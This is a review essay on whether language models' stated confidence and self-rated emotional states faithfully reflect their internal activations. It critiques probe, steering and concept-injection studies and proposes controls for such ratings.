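Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models have good information about their accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. In one prompt, they asked the model only to solve a problem. In another, they asked only how confident it was that it could solve the problem.

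Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often the model answered each question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. In the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on held-out questions. But the two probes' weights had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They infer that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states.

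The cosine alone can't support that inference. Let *h* be a hidden state, measured from its average, and let *w* and *v* be the weights of the two probes. Their readings are the weighted sums *w*ᵀ*h* and *v*ᵀ*h*, and the covariance of these readings is

E[(*w*ᵀ*h*)(*v*ᵀ*h*)] = *w*ᵀ E[*hh*ᵀ] *v* = *w*ᵀΣ*v*,

where Σ records how the activations vary together. The cosine depends on *w*ᵀ*v* and ignores Σ.

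Suppose a hidden state has two activations, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Two choices of weights show how misleading the cosine can be.

| *w* | *v* | Cosine similarity | Correlation between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.80 |
| (1, 0) | (−0.8, 1) | −0.62 | 0 |

In the first row, the probes are perpendicular but their readings rise and fall together. In the second, the probes point in largely opposite directions but their readings are unrelated. The cosine between two probes equals the correlation between their readings for every pair only if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

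Small cosines are even less surprising in high dimensions. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so random error in the fitted weights also pushes the cosine towards zero.

Miao and Ungar provide better evidence in an appendix, where they use several directions for each quantity and compare the two sets of readings. The strongest correlation between any combination of one set and any combination of the other never exceeded 0.40, and it was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers. Less than 9% of the variance that the probes could explain in either quantity was shared. These measures do take Σ into account, and they indicate that the two signals overlap only weakly in these models.

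Miao and Ungar steered Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for stated confidence, which moved its average confidence rating on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. They did not steer along the accuracy direction, so they did not test whether the accuracy signal also affects the rating.

Their steering direction may partly represent how cautious the model was instructed to be, and not just its self-evaluation. They built the direction by comparing hidden states for the same question under different instructions, such as one to be extremely uncertain. Because each comparison stays within one question, the direction also leaves out the differences between easy and hard questions that an accuracy probe relies on.

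### The reversal from +0.26 to −0.63

Miao and Ungar also built a confidence direction by subtracting the average for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases, and built an accuracy direction the same way. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 at layer 21. When it asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell to −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and suggest that solving a problem disrupts the representation of confidence.

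The experiment doesn't isolate reasoning as the cause. The combined prompt asked for the rating and then the solution, and the researchers read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The difference must therefore come from the request to do both tasks or from processing that the request triggers.

A cosine of −0.63 also doesn't mean that the model states lower confidence when it is more likely to be right. In the example above, a cosine of −0.62 occurs with no correlation. Comparing the AUROC of the stated numbers under the two prompts would test this more directly.

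Steering confidence during the combined task lowered the model's accuracy, so the two tasks seem to interfere. Miao and Ungar therefore run the tasks separately when they use the accuracy probe to correct stated confidence.

### Confidence in whatever the model answered

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that produce high confidence in wrong answers. When a model answered a question incorrectly, they replaced its answer with the correct one and measured how much this changed the gap between the logits for high confidence ratings, such as 90, and low ones, such as 10. They kept the cases where the correct answer sharply reduced this gap, then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to it.

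Removing a set of 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, cut the preference for high ratings by 74% to 79%. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same for different sets of questions.

Zhao and colleagues then tried other replacements in the Qwen model to check what the components respond to. In one case, the model wrongly answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

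| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

Every replacement lowered the preference for high ratings by a similar amount, and the same components were mostly responsible. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components raise confidence in the answer the model gave, whether it is right or wrong. This fits Kim and Kang's finding that models rate correct answers only slightly higher than plausible wrong ones.

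The conclusion applies to the selected cases. In another group of wrong answers, where replacing the answer with the correct one raised the model's confidence, the ten most important components were all different. The model therefore has other components that can raise its confidence when it is given the right answer.

A report can also be faithful without being sensitive to correctness. If the network strongly favours "architect", it should give "politician" a lower rating, even though "politician" is correct. The stated number would then faithfully convey a mistaken internal judgement. Researchers could test whether the components read out the model's preference by comparing answers it strongly favours with answers it barely prefers to the alternatives. If they do, they should raise confidence less for the barely preferred answers.

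Some evidence suggests that the components carry useful information as well as a general bias. Replacing the activations of the ten most important components with averages lowered Llama's ECE on one question set from 0.570 to 0.018. Steering them more gently gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161 for full replacement. Full replacement probably removed some of the information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

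### Readiness to commit to an answer

Dharshan Kumaran proposes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand behind its answer. In the experiments, a model answered a question and, in a separate request, rated its confidence. Later, given the question and its answer again, it chose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The rating request didn't mention this choice.

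Kumaran tested eight models, four of them reasoning models, on four sets of questions. For each one, Kumaran calculated how well stated confidence predicted the later decision and how well it predicted correctness:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

The gap averaged +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and rating format. For token probabilities in the non-reasoning models, it averaged +0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

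A model's stated confidence can be an honest estimate of correctness and still produce a positive gap. Suppose a model states 60% for half of its answers and 80% for the other half, and is perfectly calibrated at both levels. If it withholds every answer rated 60%, its ratings predict the decision with an AUROC of 1 but predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62. The gap is large because the decision depends on the rating alone, but correctness also depends on chance.

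Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability can predict. The remainder should be noise if both measures reflect only evidence about correctness. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49).

This rules out the simplest version of the honest estimate, but it doesn't establish that the rating reports readiness to commit. Suppose the network's own estimate of whether the answer is right contains errors. If the model uses that estimate for both its rating and its decision, the errors will affect both, so they will predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence even if it tracks the truth poorly.

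Some of the agreement between ratings and decisions may also come from the similarity of the two tasks. In both, the model judges an answer already in the prompt, whereas the token probabilities come from producing the answer.

### What the post-answer state predicts

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state immediately after the answer, before the choice to commit or withhold appeared in the prompt. A probe at layer 38 predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best probe for whether the answer was correct reached only about 0.66. A probe at the end of the question, before the answer options, predicted the decision with an AUROC of at most 0.68, so most of the information about the decision appeared after that point.

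The readings for the decision fell into two clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model withheld. This part of the state therefore looks more like a yes-or-no judgement than a smooth scale of confidence.

The two probes' readings are probably related, since the model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. The cosine of −0.01 between the probes doesn't show otherwise, for the reasons given above.

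To test causation, Kumaran took the direction that separates high from low stated confidence and removed its overlap with the corresponding direction for token probability. Steering the model towards low confidence along what remained made it withhold more answers. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already withheld few answers. Kumaran steered the model at the end of the later prompt, where it decides whether to withhold the answer. The result therefore shows that the direction can influence the decision, but not that the model's state just after the answer normally does. In Gemma 3, the two directions overlapped too much for this test to be useful, with a cosine of about 0.80.

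### Does confidence drive the decision to abstain?

The abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues is a more extensive causal test, although it concerns decisions instead of ratings. The study gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of them. Strong steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and strong steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

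The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect came from shifting confidence between the answers and the option to abstain, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

These percentages are hard to interpret. The researchers chose the cases for their steering direction by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining. The direction may therefore push the model towards or away from the abstention option itself. Their measure of shifted confidence also includes the change in the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the same as the outcome the measure is meant to explain.

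In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given percentage. Raising the percentage made it abstain more often, but it also abstained when its confidence was well above the threshold. At a token-based confidence of 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. The model may match percentages to its internal confidence poorly, or it may be biased toward abstaining when given the option.

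### Weighing three accounts

These studies suggest three accounts of stated confidence, which make different predictions.

| Account | Prediction | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The number reads out the network's evaluation of its answer | Changing the evaluation changes the number, even if the text stays the same | Swapping states supports this in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B |
| The number comes from a signal separate from internal information about accuracy | Changing the accuracy information leaves the number the same | The signals overlap weakly in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the causal test is missing |
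| The number reports readiness to commit | A higher penalty for mistakes lowers the number, even if the chance of being right stays the same | Ratings predict later decisions well, but the penalty test is missing |

The first account has the strongest causal support. In the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, the confidence rating depends partly on an internal state that forms before the model is asked for a rating. The ratings are therefore unlikely to be only the text that usually follows a question about confidence in the training data. It is still unclear whether the state represents an estimate of correctness or a readiness to commit to an answer, because swapping it would transfer either one equally well.

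The accounts are also partly compatible. After answering, a network could form a judgement that contains only some of its information about accuracy, then use that judgement for both its rating and its decision. Its ratings would reflect the judgement fairly well but would poorly reflect the full information about accuracy in its hidden states. To separate an estimate of correctness from readiness to commit, researchers could state the penalty for mistakes before asking for the rating. Kumaran's cautious and neutral prompts can't separate the two, because the model saw them only after it had given its rating.

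Differences between the models explain some of the disagreement. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Probes on the same questions separate right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. Ratings this uniform can't closely track any internal signal. Model size can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Kumaran and colleagues' result held in Qwen 2.5 7B with ten verbal classes.

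The prompts also asked for different judgements. Miao and Ungar asked models to forecast whether they could solve a problem, while in the other studies models rated an answer they had already given. A state that forms after the answer can't affect a forecast. Small changes in wording can matter too. When Zhao and colleagues asked "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" in place of their usual question, only six of the ten most important components stayed the same. Ghosh and colleagues point out that most benchmarks use a single confidence prompt, on the assumption that the wording makes no difference.

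Finally, the studies measured accuracy differently. Miao and Ungar's probe predicted how often a model would be right over 50 attempts at a question, which depends heavily on how hard the question is. Kumaran's probe predicted whether one particular answer was right. A network could represent question difficulty well and still have little information about which of its answers to equally hard questions are wrong.

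## Checking whether the question changes the state being rated

Researchers can check a stated confidence of 95% by counting how many of the answers given with that confidence are correct. When a model rates its own happiness as 7 out of 9, there are no answers to check, so they can only compare the rating with a measurement of the model's internal state. Asking for the rating may change that state.

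The question leaves earlier hidden states unchanged. But the model computes the rating at a new position, after the question, and its state there may differ from its state during the conversation. The number could then describe how the model responds to the question rather than the earlier state the user asked about.

### What makes a report introspective

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. The account most likely came from imitating human writers.

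Comșa and Shanahan also asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low setting, the model described its recent replies as consistent and correctly answered "low". They accept this as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the model's text, which in turn affected its answer. But one correct answer is weak evidence, because a model that always answered "low" would also have been right, and at a high setting the same prompt led the model to deny having a temperature.

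Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard with four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: if the state were different, the description would change accordingly.
- Internality: the state influences the description inside the network, and not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the network registers that it is in the state before reporting it, instead of simply turning the state into words.

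Each report below fails a different criterion.

| Report | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| "I read the poem aloud several times" | None | Accuracy |
| "I am a transformer-based language model", learned in training | Accuracy | Grounding |
| "My temperature is low", inferred from its own replies | Accuracy, grounding | Internality |
| "I am thinking about love", when a researcher has stimulated activity that favours the word "love" | Accuracy, grounding, internality | Metacognitive representation |

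A numeric rating is harder to get right than a yes-or-no report, because the number has to rise and fall with the state as it varies in ordinary conversations.

### Ratings before and after the question

Martorell and Bianchi tested ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday ones, and the other forty, such as another rejected job application, were meant to bring out a particular state.

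After each of the model's responses, the researchers copied the conversation and added a request to the copy to rate, for example, "how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9". The original conversation continued without the question. The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If a model gave "5" a probability of 0.7 and "6" a probability of 0.3, its rating was 5.3.

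To build a probe for wellbeing, they instructed the model to be happy in one set of responses and sad in another, and used the difference between the average hidden states. They built the other three probes the same way and read each one in three places:

- before the question, averaged over the response that precedes it;
- after the question, at the token that opens the model's answer;
- at the same kind of opening token when the user's real next message took the question's place.

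The table gives averages over the eight models. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the rating rises when the probe reading rises by one standard deviation, after allowing for the drift over turns.

| State | Change in rating, turns 1 to 10 | Change in earlier probe reading, turns 1 to 10 | Link with probe before question | Link with probe after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
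| Wellbeing | +0.70 points | −0.63 SD | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | +0.86 points | −0.51 SD | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | +0.46 points | −0.33 SD | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 points | +0.64 SD | 0.03 | 0.09 |

For three of the four states, the ratings rose over the conversation while the probe readings fell.

Eight models and four states make 32 pairs. Before the question, 13 pairs showed a significant positive link between the probe and the rating, and in those the probe explained 2.0% of the rating's variance (a correlation of about 0.14). After the question, 19 pairs did, and the probe explained 13.6% (a correlation of about 0.37). Selecting only significant pairs inflates both figures. Across all 32 pairs, the probe explained 1.0% of the variance before the question and 8.4% after it.

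Even 8.4% may be too high. The model produces its rating from the hidden state at the opening token, so a probe there may partly read the digit the model is about to output. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this possibility.

### What the displacement means

The question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the reading at the opening token after an ordinary message. A uniform shift of that size would not be a problem by itself, because it would keep the conversations in the same order.

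The loss of order is more damaging. Readings at the opening tokens of two consecutive responses had a median correlation of 0.50. Readings taken after the rating question had a correlation of only 0.12 with those taken after the ordinary message it replaced. The spread of the readings also shrank to about a fifth of its usual size.

A request to rate the length of the last response, also from 0 to 9, moved the readings as much as the happiness question did, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. The wellbeing reading fell by 2.81 on average after the happiness question and by 2.85 after the length question, so the drop wasn't caused by asking about feelings and doesn't show that such questions make models sadder. The answer format is a more likely cause, because readings at an opening token correlate moderately with the tone of the response that follows, and here the response was a single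 digit.

Some effect of the earlier conversation remained after the question. Across conversations, the correlation between the rating and the probe reading taken after the question rose from 0.14 on the first turn to 0.30 on the last four. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last response, instead of how it felt now, raised the rating's correlation with the earlier probe reading by only 0.05 at most.

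### Which state, and whose?

A happiness rating should follow the wellbeing probe more closely than the probes for other states. After the question, a rating was most strongly linked to its own probe in only 9 of the 32 pairs, and randomly reassigning the probes would give 8. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating's link was 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

Overlap between the probes explains little of this. The correlation between two probes' readings accounted for about 11% of the variation in how strongly a rating was linked to another state's probe. Ratings of different states were also more positively correlated with each other (0.23 on average) than the earlier probe readings were (−0.10).

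Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed. The models' self-ratings rose by 0.27 to 0.38 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in their ratings of the user. The link between self-ratings and ratings of "the assistant" was weaker than this for focus and only slightly stronger for the other three states. The self-ratings may therefore reflect the general tone of the conversation more than anything specific to the model.

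Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models distinguished themselves from the user more clearly, but their ratings did not match the earlier probe readings any better. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so this trend may not hold for today's leading models.

### Why steering can move a poor measure

Steering along a state's probe direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 pairs. On average, the happiness rating was 2.1 points higher when the model was steered towards happiness than when it was steered towards sadness, and the corresponding differences for the other ratings were 0.9 to 1.0 points. These results are compatible with the weak links above because a rating can respond to a state without being a good measure of it.

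Suppose a rating is

*r* = 5 + 0.2*x* + 1.4*y*,

where *x* is the state in question and *y* is everything else that affects the number. If *x* and *y* vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of *r* is 0.04 + 1.96, or 2, and *x* explains only 2% of it. Steering *x* from −5 to +5 still raises the rating by 2 points. The intervention works because it pushes *x* much further than it normally goes.

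The change in the rating also depends on which part of the text is steered. Martorell and Bianchi steered different parts separately in Llama 3.2 3B, and the table shows how many points the rating changed for each.

| State | All the text | Only before the question | From the question onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
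| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering before the question had almost no effect on the ratings, except for focus. Steering only the last response changed no rating by more than 0.05 points, although it moved the probe reading on that response by 9 to 16 times its normal spread. This is the best evidence that the rating doesn't report the earlier state, but it comes from one small model.

Some of the steering effect may not be specific to the probed states. In the two smallest Llama models, the probe direction moved the rating more than any of the 20 random directions did in only four of eight cases. In the 1-billion-parameter model, random directions shifted some ratings by almost 4 points.

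Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the opposite failure in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained models to report internal values that could be measured exactly, such as the activation of a single neuron. For neurons, the report came from a numerical output added to the network rather than from text. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the natural activations. But when the researchers replaced an activation with a different value, many reports did not change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to predict the activation from other information that usually accompanies it, which the researchers call causal bypass. Training on replaced values largely fixed this and also made reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

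Their test therefore has two parts.

| Report follows natural values | Report follows replaced values | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It reads the quantity |
| Yes | No | It relies on something correlated with the quantity |
| No | Yes | It responds to the intervention but doesn't read the natural quantity |

The affective ratings come closest to the last row.

### Whether the probes are a fair standard

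A weak link between ratings and probe readings could also mean the probes are bad. Martorell and Bianchi checked the probes in two ways that didn't involve ratings. First, they steered responses in opposite directions and had another model judge which response sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. The judge chose the expected response 63% to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%. Second, they gave the models opposing instructions, such as to respond in the happiest or saddest way possible, and removed the instruction before reading the probe. The readings differed in the expected direction in all 32 pairs, and significantly in 31.

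Noise in the probes would weaken their links with the ratings, but it can't be the main reason those links are weak. The wellbeing and impulsivity probes separated test texts far better than the interest and focus probes did. If noise were the main problem, the readings from both probes before the question should have had stronger links with the ratings than those from the other two. Wellbeing did, at 0.11, but the figure for impulsivity was only 0.03.

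A more serious concern is that the probes may measure the tone of the text. The instructions used to build the wellbeing probe asked for a clearly happy or sad tone, and other researchers have found that emotion probes respond to the feelings of any character in a text. Martorell and Bianchi accept this, but reply that a self-report that doesn't track even the affect of the model's last response measures that affect poorly. The reply is sound, but a rating might still report some state that no probe captured. Anyone who relies on the rating would have to identify that state.

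The study used one wording per state and a single scale, with no reasoning before the answer. Confidence ratings may also behave differently, since in Gemma 3 27B they depend partly on a state that forms before the model is asked for a rating.

### Detecting injected concepts

Researchers get better evidence that models can report on their own activity when they insert a state themselves. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted those on ordinary text, and added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. This suggests that the report drew on the model's internal state rather than its earlier output. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at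 the best layer and injection strength. Lindsey warns that other details in such replies may be invented.

Another of Lindsey's experiments examined a state that preceded the question. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it didn't belong, and when asked about it, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have drawn on the earlier activations.

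In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of access in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation, removed it, and then asked whether an injection had occurred. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how models might access earlier states, the figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

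The signal was much stronger inside the network. When the researchers converted intermediate hidden states into words, "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the final layers. A model's denial can therefore leave out information that was available shortly before the output, but that doesn't make the denial dishonest.

Prompting doesn't help every model. The same document lowered accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B from 75% to 38%. In Qwen, injections also shifted answers to some unrelated questions, mainly ones people often get wrong. Some of these shifts were larger than the shifts in answers about the injection. But Qwen could often identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, and a general disturbance wouldn't enable it to do that.

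Answers to yes-or-no questions are especially easy to misread. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which seemed to detect strong injections at the earliest layer 97% of the time. But the same injections also pushed the model toward "yes" on questions like whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. They raised the logit for "yes", relative to "no", by 3.22 on those questions and 3.19 on the detection question.

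### How an injection reaches the answer

Asking where the injection occurred avoids the bias towards "yes". In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. When nothing was injected, they answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time. The researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so these rates don't apply to concepts in general.

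The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that move information between tokens. Heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affect whether the model reports any injection. One or two router heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers combined gate activity from an injection at one word with router activity from an injection at another, the answer usually matched the position from the router activity. Resetting the gate heads to their normal activity suppressed reports even when the router heads carried a location, so a network can contain the right information and still answer "none".

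Locating an injection may require little self-knowledge, however. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences and compared how often a probe and the model itself identified it at different stages of training. In OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 98.3% of the time early in training, when the model's own answers were still at chance. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. The architecture itself carries forward the trace of a strong injection, so success at this task is weak evidence of access to subtler states.

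*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a failure of self-report for a state closer to those in welfare questionnaires. An injected pain state changed models' behaviour and remained decodable where the answer formed, and researchers could train a model to name it without error. But apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, none of their ways of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did.

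### Strengths, activations and decision weights

Detecting a state is different from reporting its size. Hahami and colleagues came closer to testing magnitude by injecting the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asking the model which injection was stronger. With injections at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time for strengths of 3 and 7, and 73% for strengths of 2 and 6. With injections at layer 15 or later, it did no better than guessing.

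Like a comparison of two dot arrays, this task shows that the model has some graded information, but not whether it could state either strength. The pattern also differs from Weber's law, which predicts that 2 and 6 would be easier to tell apart than 3 and 7. Both pairs differ by 4, but 6 is three times 2, while 7 is only about 2.3 times 3.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead define the quantity by example in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They gave a model sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each labelled by whether the model's own activation along a chosen direction was high or low, then asked it to label a new sentence. Llama-3.1-8B improved with more examples. It did best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences, and better on directions along which its activations varied more. It remained well below what an ideal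 observer of the activations could achieve.

A model can succeed at this without access to its activations. If high activation usually accompanies immoral behaviour, the model can label the sentences by their meaning, as any reader could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) raises a similar objection to the experiments in which models try to control their activations, and finds significant control in only some settings under a stricter design. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence of real access, since models' labels for their own belief states shifted when researchers changed those states directly.

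In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied numbers that models reported in text. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each person's choices depended on five attributes, such as ceiling height, with random weights between −100 and 100. The training data included 50 choices per person but not the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

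| Model | Correlation between reported and estimated weights | After training on accurate reports | Original model without preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.01 |

The researchers tested the trained reports on people whose weights had not appeared in the training. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and the near-zero correlations for the original models confirm this. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, far more than the affective ratings achieved. Even so, a reported weight of 80 may be too large or too small.

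The estimated weights describe behaviour, not a measured internal state. Training may have taught the model facts about Macbeth's tastes that it uses separately when it chooses and when it describes him. Changing a weight inside the network and checking whether the report changes to match would test this. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected.

### Controls for a rating

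These checks apply to any state for which researchers can build a probe.

1. Copy the conversation before asking, so that no rating affects later turns. Read the probe over the preceding response, at the start of the answer, and at the same position after an ordinary message. A rating that measures the earlier state should follow the first reading, both within a conversation and between conversations.
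2. Ask an unrelated question with the same answer format, such as the length of the last response from 0 to 9. If both questions move the probe equally, the format or the interruption is responsible. To separate these, ask another unrelated question that calls for a full sentence.
3. Ask for the same rating of the user. Then give the transcript to another model and have it rate the assistant. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) uses a comparison of this kind, in which a model's answers must predict its own internal probabilities better than a nearly identical model's would. If the outside rating follows the probe just as well, the self-rating provides no evidence of special access.
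4. Compare the rating with probes for other states, and repeat the comparison after randomly reassigning the probes. The rating should follow its own probe more often than chance would produce.
5. Steer the model only before the question, using shifts no larger than the state's natural variation, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size.

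## Deciding which fault a gap shows

To interpret the results of tests of order, scale and causation, we first have to establish what the model's statement means, because that determines which internal magnitude it should match, if any.

### Claims about the world and claims about the speaker

"There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow" is a claim about the weather. Such forecasts are well calibrated if it rains after about 70% of them, whatever happened inside the network. "I am 70% sure that it will rain" is a claim about the speaker, so only the speaker's state can make it true or false.

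Suppose a model's internal estimate of the chance of rain is 40%, but it writes "There is a 70% chance of rain". One reason to call this unfaithful is that people who sincerely assert something normally accept it. "There is a 70% chance of rain, but I'd put it at 40%" sounds contradictory. A listener who hears only the first half will wrongly assume that the speaker's own estimate is 70%.

However, speakers also pass on numbers they haven't judged. A newsreader can read out a 70% forecast without having a view about the weather, and a model can copy one from a web page. The gap may also come from comparing the stated number with the wrong internal quantity, such as the token probability of "heads" when the claim is about how often a coin lands heads.

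A gap therefore makes a claim about the world unfaithful only if the internal magnitude estimates the same event and the reply presents the number as the model's own judgement. An unfaithful claim may still be accurate. If it rains on 70% of such days, the internal 0.40 is the worse estimate.

Requests for confidence mix the two kinds of claim. Kim and Kang asked for the probability that a guess was correct, which is literally a question about the world. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked for a rating from 0 (no belief in the answer) to 10 (full confidence), which is a question about the speaker. The two questions can have different correct answers, as when a person feels sure of a childhood memory but accepts that such memories are often wrong.

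### If models learned the phrase from people

People often say "I'm 70% sure" to hedge a claim, not to describe their own minds. Someone who answers "I'm pretty sure" when asked whether a shop is open is mostly talking about the shop. A model trained on such conversations could learn to use such phrases wherever a person would, without drawing on any internal estimate.

Yona and colleagues warned in 2026 that a model might, for example, learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare. Its hedges would still be informative to users, since models make more mistakes about rare things. But "I am 70% sure" would not be a faithful report of the model's internal confidence, even when that confidence happened to be 0.70, because the hedge would be a response to the rare topic. Fixed training examples can encourage this. If an example expresses doubt about a fact for which the model's internal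 confidence is high, the model learns to express doubt that doesn't match its confidence.

But whether the number reports an internal magnitude depends on how the trained network produces it, not on where the phrase came from. Children also learn "I'm sure" from other people, and they come to use it when they are sure. The swapping tests on Gemma 3 27B suggest that imitation isn't the whole explanation in that model.

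### Four standards of faithfulness

Researchers use "faithful" for several relations between a statement and an internal state.

| Standard | Requirement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in value | The model states an internal 0.60 as 60% | The match may be a coincidence |
| Consistent mapping | Higher internal values get higher stated numbers | The number may follow something that merely accompanies the state |
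| Causal dependence | Changing the right state changes the number | The number may be on the wrong scale |
| No intent to mislead | The model does not choose the number to create a false belief | The number may have no connection with the state |

Zhang and colleagues found that the first two differ in practice. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, and compared each rating with the probability the model gave its chosen option. Across individual answers, the correlation averaged only 0.135. The table compares base models with instruction-tuned ones.

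| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated and token-based confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the two | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The instruction-tuned models' mapping was slightly but not significantly more consistent, and their values were further off. Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off with the spread of the ratings. More widely spread ratings correlated more strongly with the token probabilities but were also further from them.

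Models' ratings can map consistently onto their token probabilities even when their answers are inaccurate. On one task, which involved humorous misspellings of names, the models often chose the wrong option, yet their ratings followed their token probabilities unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have depended on how familiar the names looked.

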